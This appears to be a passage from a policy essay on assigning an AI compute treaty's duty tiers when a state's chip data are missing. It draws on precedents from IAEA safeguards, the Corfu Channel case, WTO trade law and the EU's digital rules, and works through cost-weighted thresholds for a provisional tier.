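Each year the IAEA publishes a conclusion for each state where it applies safeguards. The strongest, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. For many states, the agency concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it has not finished looking for undeclared material or lacks the legal powers to look thoroughly. It can also say that it cannot draw any conclusion.

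For 2024, the agency drew conclusions for 175 of 190 states, and the other 15 all had the original small quantities protocol, according to the IAEA. A table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) gives the breakdown:

| Result for 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 92 |
| A narrower conclusion under other kinds of agreement | 8 |
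| No conclusion, because of the original protocol | 15 |

The same table appears to show that no states lacked a conclusion for this reason in 2023. This changed within a year because the agency decided that states had had long enough to update their protocols and that it could no longer vouch for countries it had no right to inspect. The protocols themselves had not become weaker.

The absence of a conclusion means that the evidence is insufficient, not that the agency has found compliance or breach. The agency could withhold its assurance from the 15 states without anyone accusing them of anything, and all 15 may have had almost no nuclear material.

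Iran lost its conclusion for a different reason. The agency could draw none for 2025 about the uranium that Iran had declared at several facilities, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). The Board had separately found Iran in breach of its agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks. That finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully with questions about undeclared material and activities, not the uranium that inspectors later lost track of.

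### Whether doubt should bring stricter duties

Supporters of stricter duties can argue that if 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are unaccounted for, other states face the same risk whether Iran is hiding the material or cannot safely dig it out. Waiting for proof of diversion could mean acting only after Iran has a bomb.

A mild response would also reward governments that shut out inspectors. Only Iran can open the tunnels, so it makes sense for Iran to bear the burden of proof. Courts and trade authorities sometimes go further and infer that evidence a party withholds would have hurt its case.

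Nuclear law already supports a limited version of this argument. Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement lets the Board act, for example by reporting the state to the UN Security Council, when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, even if nobody has proved that one took place. But the Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and must consider how much assurance the existing checks provide. In the same resolution of June 2025, the Board found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion in Iran.

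A state may not be to blame for missing data. The IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of its declared material. It still concluded that Ukraine's declared material had remained in peaceful use, and found no signs of a proliferation concern. An automatic penalty for missing data would have punished Ukraine for access problems caused by Russia's invasion.

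Iran's ambassador similarly blamed the situation on the American and Israeli attacks in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025). The argument has some force. If a rule ignored why a site could not be inspected, a rival could bomb the site and then demand heavier duties because it was uninspected. Iran also has reason to fear that disclosing exactly where its uranium is would help someone choose the next targets. A register of data centres could be equally useful to an attacker.

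But this does not explain all of Iran's conduct. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design elsewhere, such as at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, so nobody would have had to enter a damaged tunnel. By November the agency still had not seen the plans. Iran may have worried about leaks, but refusing this easier check weakens its claim that inspections are impracticable.

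Stricter duties may also achieve little if a state is already refusing to meet its existing ones. Iran took the Board's demand in November 2025 as an occasion to cancel the Cairo agreement, though the agreement had not got inspectors into the bombed sites in ten weeks. Inspectors continued to visit undamaged facilities until the attacks in February, so it is hard to judge how much the demand set back inspections.

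Another objection concerns the agency's independence. Its staff can now admit that they don't know something without deciding a state's punishment. If that admission automatically triggered heavy duties, powerful governments would press the staff to find just enough evidence for a conclusion, or not quite enough.

Extra checks are much easier to justify than automatic punishment. The IAEA already considers the type of conclusion it has drawn about a state when deciding how much inspection effort that state needs. It also considers how quickly the state could obtain material for a weapon, and gives more attention to routes that would take less than two years. Under this approach, a country with an old protocol and no nuclear industry might only need to send an initial report and accept a visit, while Iran would need urgent inspections of every site that could contain its uranium.

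A compute treaty could respond to doubt in the same way. If a state with little electricity had an incomplete register, the technical body could ask for one visit. If a state's last verified stock was large enough for a dangerous training run, losing access to it could trigger immediate inspections and stop chip imports until inspectors completed a new count. A state that could not admit inspectors because of a war or an attack should be able to offer other evidence, such as power records. It would still stay in the heavier tier in the meantime, because its chips would be just as dangerous.

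## Deciding on the facts available: trade law and the EU's digital rules

Only Iran can open the tunnels at Isfahan, so everyone else has to draw conclusions from satellite images and old measurements. Courts and regulators often have the same problem, because the party they are judging controls the evidence. Judges, trade authorities and the European Commission have found different ways to decide anyway.

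### The Corfu Channel judgment

On 22 October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu. The British Navy had swept that channel in 1944 and found it clear. Three weeks after the explosions, the navy swept it again and found a new minefield.

In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania was responsible for mines in the channel. Britain suggested that Albania had laid them itself, but offered no evidence, and Albania had no navy. Britain also accused Albania of arranging for two Yugoslav ships to lay them. A witness said he had seen the ships loading mines in a Yugoslav port, but the Court rejected the charge because such a grave accusation required more certainty.

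The remaining claim was that Albania must at least have known about the minelaying. Albania had exclusive control of its territory, so Britain could hardly get direct proof. The Court therefore allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

There was a lot of circumstantial evidence. Albania watched the channel so closely that its coastal forces had fired towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts calculated that laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. In their test on a moonless night in January 1949, observers spotted a small blacked-out motor ship at 570 metres and could still see it at about 1,900 metres. After the British found the minefield, Albania protested about British ships in its waters but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. The Court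 concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible.

The Court still required Britain to prove its case. Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof, although a state in that position may have to explain what happened and can't simply plead ignorance. Any inference also had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". The Court drew no adverse conclusion when Britain withheld some of its naval orders on grounds of secrecy, so it did not treat every refusal to produce evidence as suspicious.

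A technical body could probably prove beyond reasonable doubt that a government knew about a very large data centre on its territory, for example from a new power line and guards at the gate. It would find it much harder to prove how many chips are inside, and therefore which side of a tier boundary the state is on.

The Court was deciding whether a state had broken international law, which justifies a demanding standard of proof. Assigning a tier is not an accusation, so a treaty could accept weaker evidence for it. Trade authorities already apply a lower standard.

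### Facts available in trade investigations

When a government subsidises its exporters, they can undercut competitors abroad. The importing country may respond with a countervailing duty, an extra import tax that offsets the subsidy. To set the rate, its trade authority has to know how large the subsidy is, but the foreign government and the exporters hold most of the records.

Under Article 12.7 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (1994), an authority investigating subsidies may decide on the basis of "the facts available" when a government or company refuses access to necessary information, fails to provide it within a reasonable time, or significantly impedes the investigation. The rule is a useful precedent for compute tiers because it applies to governments as well as companies.

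The agreement also protects those under investigation. They get at least 30 days to answer a questionnaire. The authority must take account of any difficulty they have in supplying the data, especially if they are small companies, and give them any practicable help. Before making a final decision, it must tell them the essential facts on which the decision is based.

The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, limited what an authority can do with this power. A legal commentary, *US-Carbon Steel (India) (DS436), and US-CVD (China) (DS437)* (2015), sets out two of the limits. The authority must consider any substantiated facts that a party supplies, even if that party's answer is incomplete. It should generally use only facts that may "reasonably replace" the missing ones, though the replacements can come from secondary sources.

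Suppose an exporter has a $50 million loan from a state bank but won't disclose the interest rate. Similar borrowers pay the state bank 4 percent, while commercial banks charge 7 percent. The authority could reasonably estimate the subsidy at 3 percent of the loan, or $1.5 million a year. It could not ignore documents proving the size of the loan, or treat the whole $50 million as a gift because the exporter withheld the interest rate.

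The test therefore rules out choosing a figure simply to punish a party for its silence. In *US-Carbon Steel (India)*, the WTO Appellate Body accepted in 2014 that an authority may still consider a party's failure to cooperate when it weighs the available facts, but that failure cannot replace the facts.

A later dispute concerned a practice that crossed that line. The US Commerce Department asked exporters whether they had received any other forms of government assistance. If its investigators then found something the exporter had not mentioned, the department treated it as a subsidy that justified a duty. Canada complained, and in 2020 the WTO Appellate Body upheld a finding that this practice broke Article 12.7, with one member writing a separate opinion. An unreported payment means that the exporter's answer was incomplete, but it may not be a subsidy. Similarly, finding an undeclared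 data centre would show that a state's register was wrong, but the technical body would still need evidence of how many chips were there.

Trade law has no equivalent of the fixed margin that Kyoto's reviewers added to their estimates. An exporter can therefore gain by withholding its data if it knows its true subsidy is well above any figure the authority could reasonably substitute. The authority can reduce this advantage by choosing the least favourable of several plausible figures, if it can explain the choice.

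### Provisional duties and refunds

A subsidy investigation normally has to finish within a year and may never take more than 18 months. Domestic producers could go out of business in that time, so the importing country can charge a provisional duty. It must first make a preliminary finding that a subsidy exists and is injuring domestic producers, and judge that the duty is necessary to prevent further injury during the investigation. The duty can start no earlier than 60 days after the investigation opens and can last up to four months.

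Importers cover a provisional duty with a cash deposit or a bond. Suppose they bring in $10 million of goods during the four months at a provisional rate of 12 percent, and deposit $1.2 million. If the authority's final decision applies to that period, there are three possible results:

| Final rate | Duty at that rate | What happens to the $1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $0.8 million | The authority keeps $0.8 million and refunds $0.4 million |
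| 15% | $1.5 million | The authority keeps it all but can't collect the other $0.3 million |
| No duty | $0 | The authority refunds it all |

The final rate of 15 percent would apply in full to later imports. Corrections to the provisional period are therefore retroactive only when they help the importer. This is fair to importers, who set their prices before they could know the final rate. It also gives the authority a reason to set the provisional rate high, since it can refund an excess but can't recover a shortfall. The four-month limit restricts the harm from an excessive rate, but a refund doesn't bring back customers lost when prices rose.

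If the authority finds only a threat of future injury, it normally has to return the deposits and can charge the final duty only from then on. If a sudden flood of subsidised imports causes damage that would be hard to repair, it can sometimes charge the final duty on goods that arrived up to 90 days before the provisional duty began. This discourages exporters from rushing goods in before the duty starts. A state that expected to move into a heavier compute tier would have a similar reason to hurry chip purchases or a large training run.

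A compute treaty could easily apply the same kind of refund to inspection fees. Training runs can't be undone, so the closest equivalent to a deposit is a delay. A state that postpones a disputed run loses some time but can still carry it out if the run turns out to belong in the light tier.

### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

Some EU laws first classify a company by its size, then let the company argue that size is misleading in its case. The *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", very large online platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a competitor's without good reason.

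The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these conditions:

- It had at least €7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and it offers the same service in at least three member countries.
- The service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year.
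- The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company has two months to notify the European Commission that it meets the thresholds. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. If the company fails to supply the required information, the Commission can still designate it using the information available, so withholding data does not keep a company out of the more heavily regulated class.

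According to *Are you a CPS provider?*, a guide by the law firm Linklaters, the company must rebut the presumption with well-supported arguments that exceptional circumstances make it unsuitable for designation despite its size. The Commission may reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If the arguments meet that standard, the Commission can open a longer market investigation.

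In September 2023 the Commission accepted companies' arguments that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important enough gateways to fall under the rules, even though they met the thresholds.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, met the threshold for market value but not the one for EU turnover. It contested its designation, arguing that its value came mostly from its business in China. The EU's General Court dismissed its challenge in July 2024, reasoning that a company's worldwide value can indicate its financial strength and its potential to make money from European users. ByteDance appealed. Earlier that year, the court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, so ByteDance had to comply in the meantime.

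ByteDance and the Commission agreed on the company's value but disagreed about what could be inferred from it about the company's position in Europe. A similar dispute could arise over whether to count chips by owner, location or user. A state might accept the technical body's count of its chips but argue that foreign companies use most of them.

### The presumption for large AI models

The EU's AI Act works in much the same way, with a threshold based on compute. Under *Article 51*, which the European Commission has published online, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) falls into a stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would perform that many in about 28 hours.

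Developers in this class must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers such as those to public health and safety. They must also evaluate their models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and cyberattack.

The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that developers allocate chips long before a large training run, so they should estimate the total compute before the run starts and may have to notify the Commission before the run finishes. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use in case it goes over.

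Along with the notification, a developer can argue that its model is exceptional and does not present systemic risks. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission wants evidence such as test scores, forecasts of the model's abilities and details of its design. Safety measures do not justify an exemption, because the developer must keep assessing and controlling the underlying risk. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond.

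The Commission also takes "high-impact" to mean capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models at the time. A developer just above 10^25 should therefore find it easier to rebut the presumption as the leading models improve, so rebuttal can partly make up for an outdated threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold itself. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records, but left the 10^25 presumption in place.

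According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can also designate models on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The guidelines give different dates for the start and end of the duties, depending on how a model came to be classified:

| What happens | Effect on the heavier duties |
|---|---|
| The developer notifies, and the Commission rejects its arguments | They apply from when the model had high-impact capabilities |
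| The developer notifies, and the Commission accepts its arguments | They end when the Commission tells the developer |
| The developer fails to notify, and the Commission designates the model | They apply from when the model had high-impact capabilities, and the developer may face a fine |
| The Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact under wider criteria | They apply from when the Commission tells the developer |

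A developer that challenges its classification must therefore carry out the heavier duties in the meantime, and hiding a model doesn't delay the date they begin. But if the Commission designates a model under the wider criteria, which are partly a matter of judgment, the developer isn't liable for the period before it was told. A compute treaty could likewise distinguish a state that concealed chips from one that the technical body reclassified under a judgment the state could not have predicted.

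The Commission can also reverse an exemption if the facts change substantially or the developer's information turns out to have been incomplete or misleading. In either case, the developer must notify the Commission again. A developer whose model was designated under the wider criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months. These waiting periods prevent constant appeals, but they would be long for a state whose chip stock was changing quickly.

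The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain.

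It is unclear whether any developer has contested a classification under the AI Act. Developers submit notifications and requests for reassessment through a confidential system, so a dispute might not become public unless it reached a court. For now, the gatekeeper cases are better evidence of how companies use a right of rebuttal.

### Estimating a training run

Developers estimate their own training compute, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines offer two methods. One, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by their speed in actual use and the running time. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at half their peak 16-bit speed perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

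The other method starts from the model. For many large language models, a good approximation is:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the internal values that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. An inspector with access to both sets of records could check one result against the other.

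Developers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report, but they must document their assumptions. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Because the developer compares its best estimate with the threshold and doesn't have to add a safety margin, it has some room to choose a favourable method. With the same permitted error and a tier boundary of 100,000 H100-equivalents, any state that reported between about 77,000 and 143,000 could belong on the other side of the boundary.

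The guidelines remove one source of ambiguity by counting every operation equally, whatever the number format. If a developer uses a model to generate 100 samples of private training data and keeps only the best 10, it must count the operations for all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. It can also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one, so the smaller model can gain abilities from a very large training run and still have a modest official total.

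These rules depend on the Commission knowing that the model exists. The threshold determines what the Commission can infer from a compute figure, but it doesn't help when a developer has concealed that figure. A study for the Commission, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, treats verifying undeclared training runs as a separate challenge.

### From companies to states

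A company that sells AI models in the EU has to follow the AI Act wherever it is based. If it doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it or order it to withdraw the model from the European market. A state, by contrast, can refuse to join a treaty or leave it later, and no regulator has similar power over it.

Trade law avoids this problem because imported goods have to pass through customs, where the importing country can collect a duty without the foreign government's cooperation. States that make AI chips could similarly sell fewer chips to a state that withholds its figures. This would work well against countries that import all their chips but less well against China, which also makes its own.

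It is also fairer to put the burden of proof on a company than on a government. A developer knows how much compute it bought for a training run because it had to plan and pay for it. A government may have no such records for chips that private companies own. Under a compute treaty, it would be reasonable to presume that a state knows about its own military data centres and the largest commercial ones, but presuming that it had hidden thousands of small ones would require more evidence.

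Companies and states also have different reasons for secrecy. EU law requires the Commission to protect business secrets, and a company can usually trust it not to pass them to a competitor. A treaty's technical body would employ people from rival states, so governments would have more to fear from a leak. The Commission could demand a company's records, but the treaty body might have to accept indirect evidence, such as total electricity use, for military data centres.

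Finally, a company can challenge the Commission in a court whose rulings bind both. It is harder for states to challenge a bad decision or enforce a good one. The WTO's Appellate Body had restrained the use of facts available, but the United States blocked appointments to it until it could no longer hear appeals. It lost its last member in November 2020. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in December 1949. Albania refused, and the two governments did not settle until 1992.

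## Comparing the cases and building a rule for compute tiers

A compute treaty could combine parts of several existing rules, but it could not copy any one of them. The table compares the seven institutional precedents with the outside estimates of China's AI compute.

| Case | Status while data are missing | Presumption | Who estimates | Effect of better data | Which figure benefits the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
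| AI compute in China | None, because no treaty applies | None | Independent researchers | Researchers revise the estimate | Lower, if it hides purchases from export controls |
| UN budget | A full budget share | The staff's best estimate, with no margin | UN Statistics Division | Changes the next scale only | Lower |
| IMF quotas | The existing quota stays | Past data or an economist's estimate | IMF staff | Changes the next calculation, but new quotas need agreement | Usually higher |
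| Montreal Protocol | A temporary class, with a time limit if it is the lighter one | None fixed in advance | Ozone Secretariat | Past years normally keep their class | Lower for the class, higher for the baseline |
| Kyoto Protocol | The reviewers' figure fills the gap | A deliberately unfavourable estimate | Expert reviewers | Replaces yearly figures but not the base year | Higher for the base year, lower afterwards |
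| EU budget | Payments based on a forecast | The forecast | The Commission and member states | Corrects past payments | Lower |
| Nuclear safeguards | Existing duties continue | No assurance without evidence | IAEA | Shows the present stock but not its full history | Lower |
| Trade law and EU digital rules | A provisional duty, or full duties during a challenge | The facts available, or a size threshold | Trade authority or European Commission | Refunds excess import duty; a successful rebuttal ends the heavier duties | Lower |

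The last column affects what a treaty body can infer from missing data. An IMF member that doesn't report is probably not hiding a large economy, because a larger one would bring it more votes. If the heavy compute tier brought only inspections, a state that filed no register might well be hiding chips.

### When withholding data pays

Suppose again that the boundary between light and heavy duties is 100,000 H100-equivalents. If states that don't report go into the light tier by default, a state with 140,000 can avoid the heavy tier by not reporting. A state with 60,000 gets the light tier whether it reports or not, so it has little reason to pay for a count. If the default is the heavy tier, the state with 60,000 can move to the light tier by reporting, and the state with 140,000 gains nothing by not reporting. A state therefore benefits from withholding data whenever the default tier is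 lighter than the one its true data would give.

Economists reached a similar result for sellers who know more than their buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says the box holds at least six apples, buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven, he would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they can assume the box is empty. His best policy is therefore to state the true number.

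In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism". This skepticism leads to full disclosure if communication costs nothing and the buyers can tell when the seller is withholding information.

An apple seller can prove that a box holds at least a certain number of apples by opening it. A government that wants the light tier has a harder task, because it must prove that it has no more than a certain number of chips.

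Grossman also considers goods whose quality is expensive to check. The seller can then offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. A government could similarly agree to lose a large deposit and move to the heavy tier if anyone found an undeclared data centre. A government with nothing to hide would risk little by agreeing, unless private companies were hiding chips from it.

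A penalty default fills a gap in a contract in a way that at least one party dislikes, which encourages people to reveal information. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea. If a sales contract leaves out the quantity, for example, a court could refuse to enforce it instead of guessing, so both sides have a reason to write the number down. Boardman's *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (2013) reports that scholars still disagree about which real rules, if any, are penalty defaults. Treaty drafters could adopt such a default openly.

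But a heavy default gives a state with 140,000 H100-equivalents no reason to reveal the exact number, and it has no effect on a government that also refuses the heavy tier's duties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a treaty could either presume that a state that refuses is hiding a substantive violation or treat the refusal itself as a procedural breach. The procedural breach is probably the better basis for a sanction such as a halt in chip sales, because nobody would have to prove that the state had trained a forbidden system.

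### States that cannot count

The seller in the apple example knows what is in the box, but some governments don't know how many chips are in their countries. A harsh default would punish those governments too.

To see how large this problem could be, suppose that 100 states must file registers and 10 of them are above the boundary. Eight of those 10 deliberately file nothing. Of the 90 states below the boundary, 18 file nothing because they can't count their chips. Not filing is then evidence that a state is above the boundary, since 31 percent of the states that don't file are above it, compared with 10 percent of all states. But a heavy default for every state that doesn't file would put 18 states in the wrong tier to catch eight.

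An offer of help could separate most honest states from most evaders. Suppose the technical body offers to send a counting team, and 15 of the 18 honest states accept but only two of the eight evaders do. Then 12 percent of the 17 states that accept are above the boundary, compared with 67 percent of the nine that refuse. The treaty could give the states that accept a short lenient period and put those that refuse in the heavy tier.

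This is much fairer than a uniform default, but it still leads to mistakes. Three honest states have refused help, perhaps because they fear spies, and would bear the heavy duties. Two evaders have accepted help to gain time. What they could do with it depends on what the lenient period allows. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft agreement, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations 78 times in 90 days.

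A lenient period should therefore relax deadlines and penalties but still require approval for large training runs. This requirement would not burden a state with 200 H100s, which would need more than a year and a half to complete a run of 10^25 operations. A state with 60,000 could finish the same run in two days, so it would have more to lose from waiting and more reason to help the counting team.

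The team would not need new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay in place, as long as the state lets them in. The team would have to look beyond the largest buildings, because several sites with about 5,000 chips each might be able to jointly carry out a large training run.

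### Weighing the two errors

So far the default has been the same for every silent state, although outsiders may know a lot about some of them. A more precise rule would use both the probability that a state belongs in the heavy tier and the harm from getting its tier wrong.

Let p be the probability that the state's true figure is above the boundary. Let Co be the cost of over-classification and Cu the cost of under-classification, both measured as the extra cost compared with choosing the right tier. The expected costs are:

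- heavy tier: (1 − p) × Co
- light tier: p × Cu

The heavy tier is the better choice when p × Cu is greater than (1 − p) × Co, which rearranges to:

p > Co ÷ (Co + Cu)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the heavy tier makes sense only when the state is more likely than not to belong there. If under-classification is four times as harmful as over-classification, a probability above 20 percent is enough.

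*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains the same rule for computer programs that sort cases into two classes. In one example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20, while approving a fraudulent payment costs it the full amount. With the bank's small gains from catching fraud and approving honest payments included, it should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4 percent, even though most of the payments refused at that level would be honest.

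Judges have a similar problem when one side asks for an interim order before the trial. The American judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, proposed granting the order if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win the case, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff from wrongly refusing the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant from wrongly granting it. With under-classification in place of Hp and over-classification in place of Hd, this is the rule for tiers.

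Posner meant the formula as an aid to judgment and accepted that courts usually can't put numbers on these factors. Even so, the law article *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* called his efforts to reduce legal procedure to formulas "an abomination in theory and practice".

False precision would be a problem for a treaty too. But a judge would have to invent new numbers in every case, whereas treaty members could negotiate a single ratio between the harms of under-classification and over-classification before anyone knew which states would miss the deadline. Leaving out the formula would still imply a judgment about those harms. For example, putting every state that missed the deadline in the light tier would in effect treat under-classification as almost harmless.

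### A worked example

Suppose a state files no register and the technical body estimates its stock from outside. The estimate is log-normal, with a 90 percent range of 30,000 to 165,000 H100-equivalents. The top is 5.5 times the bottom, about the same ratio as in Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China.

The probability that the state is above 100,000 takes three steps to calculate:

1. The median is the square root of 30,000 × 165,000, or about 70,400.
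2. The standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is ln(165,000 ÷ 30,000) ÷ 3.29 = 0.518, because the middle 90 percent of a normal curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide.
3. The boundary is ln(100,000 ÷ 70,400) ÷ 0.518 = 0.68 standard deviations above the median. About 25 percent of the curve lies beyond that point.

The state is probably in the light tier, but whether the treaty should put it there depends on the costs:

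| Cost of under-classification compared with over-classification | Heavy tier applies if p is above | Provisional tier when p is about 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Light |
| Three times as high | 25% | Almost exactly balanced |
| Four times as high | 20% | Heavy |
| Nine times as high | 10% | Heavy |

If 100 states had this same estimate, about 75 of them would belong in the light tier. Putting them all in the heavy tier would produce a total loss of 75 × Co. Putting them all in the light tier would produce a loss of 25 × Cu, which equals 100 × Co if Cu is four times Co. The heavy tier gives the smaller loss overall, but three out of four states would bear duties they should not have. The treaty should therefore make those duties as easy to reverse as possible.

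A treaty could express the same rule as a percentile, which would be easier for governments to negotiate. If wrongly assigning the light tier is considered four times as bad as wrongly assigning the heavy tier, the technical body would compare the 80th percentile of its estimate with the boundary. Here the 80th percentile is about 109,000, so the state goes into the heavy tier. Kyoto's reviewers used the 75th percentile, which corresponds to a ratio of three to one. That percentile is about 99,800 here, just below the boundary, so the state would go into the light tier.

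Small changes in the estimate could also move the state between tiers. If the median fell by 8 percent, to just under 65,000, p would drop below 20 percent. A single case announced by prosecutors can change an estimate of smuggling by more than that. To prevent frequent moves, the treaty could place a state in the heavy tier when p rises above 20 percent but return it to the light tier only when p falls below 15 percent.

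The rule gives this state a reason to provide partial evidence. If it releases electricity records that narrow the range to 35,000–140,000 and leave the median at 70,000, the probability that it is above the boundary falls to just under 20 percent. If the state had released those records before its first classification, it would have stayed out of the heavy tier.

A state whose median estimate is above 100,000 can't reach the light tier by making its figures vaguer, as long as the treaty treats under-classification as the more serious error. However wide the range becomes, the state's probability of being above the boundary stays over 50 percent.

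### When the data are two years old

Suppose a treaty accepted the UN's two-year delay for compute, and a state's latest verified figure was 20,000 H100-equivalents. At face value, that figure puts the state far below the boundary.

If the state's stock doubled every nine months, like the capacity of newly sold chips, the state would now have about 127,000. If its stock tripled each year, as the world's did in 2025, it would have 180,000. Even at the slower rate, any state that had more than about 16,000 two years ago could now be over the boundary.

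Growth rates can also change quickly. Epoch AI found that sales of new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, much faster than they have grown since. When the technical body updates an old count, it should therefore use a range that widens as the count gets older.

The boundary also becomes outdated as data centres grow. In September 2024, the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 1, reached 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The record has doubled about every seven months since, and by November 2026 the largest site had more than ten times that capacity. A boundary that once applied to states with record-breaking data centres could soon include many ordinary users of AI.

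Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents can also understate improvements in how useful chips are for particular tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A treaty concerned mainly with the running of large numbers of agents would need a boundary that changes even faster, or another measure.

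### What a later correction can undo

The harm from a wrong tier depends on how much of it a later correction can undo. Fees are the easiest case, but even there overcharging is somewhat easier to correct than undercharging, because a treaty body can always return a deposit but may never collect a debt from a government that refuses to pay.

Inspections are harder to reverse because inspectors will remember the layout of a data centre or the design of an AI system even if they destroy their notes. A late inspection may also not show what the chips did earlier.

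If the treaty wrongly delays a training run, the cost of the idle hardware can be roughly estimated. At about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. If they last four years, leaving them idle for three months wastes about $19 million. The treaty could provide for compensation for this loss, but it could not easily restore the company's position if a competitor had moved ahead.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to reduce this burden. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, for instance by letting 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The operator could still run text models for customers but could not efficiently combine the groups for a large training run. The inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code.

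A completed run is the hardest error to correct. The treaty could require the state to delete the model, but the state might keep a secret copy, and its researchers would remember what they had learned.

Irreversible gains also affect the choice of tier. Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, argues that Posner's formula leaves out half of the problem because it counts only irreversible harms. A wrong interim order can also give one side an irreversible gain, which changes how people behave before and during a dispute. For example, a company that expects to keep the results of research that infringes a patent has less reason to look for a lawful alternative. Lichtman's version of the formula adds each side's undeserved gain to the other side's harm.

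The effect on compute tiers can be large. Suppose that under-classifying a state does two units of harm to other countries, while over-classifying it does one unit of harm to the state. The heavy tier then applies if p is above 33 percent, so the state in the worked example gets the light tier. If the treaty also counts the two units that the state would gain from keeping its model as a harm of under-classification, the threshold falls to 20 percent and the state moves to the heavy tier. But over-classification might also let rivals gain one unit by seeing the state's secrets and moving ahead while it waits. Counting that gain too raises the threshold back to 33 percent. A treaty that counted the state's gain but not its rivals' would be biased towards over-classification.

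The costs differ so much between duties that one threshold for the whole tier is too crude. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that when costs vary from case to case, each case can have its own threshold. A treaty could do the same for each duty. The cost ratios in this table are assumptions:

| Provisional duty | Assumed ratio of Cu to Co | Applies if p is above | Result when p is about 25% |
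|---|---|---|---|
| Give notice of large training runs | 19 | 5% | Applies |
| Pay a deposit towards the heavy tier's fees | 9 | 10% | Applies |
| Let inspectors count chips | 9 | 10% | Applies |
| Wait for approval before large training runs | 4 | 20% | Applies |
| Let inspectors examine code and models | 1 | 50% | Does not apply |

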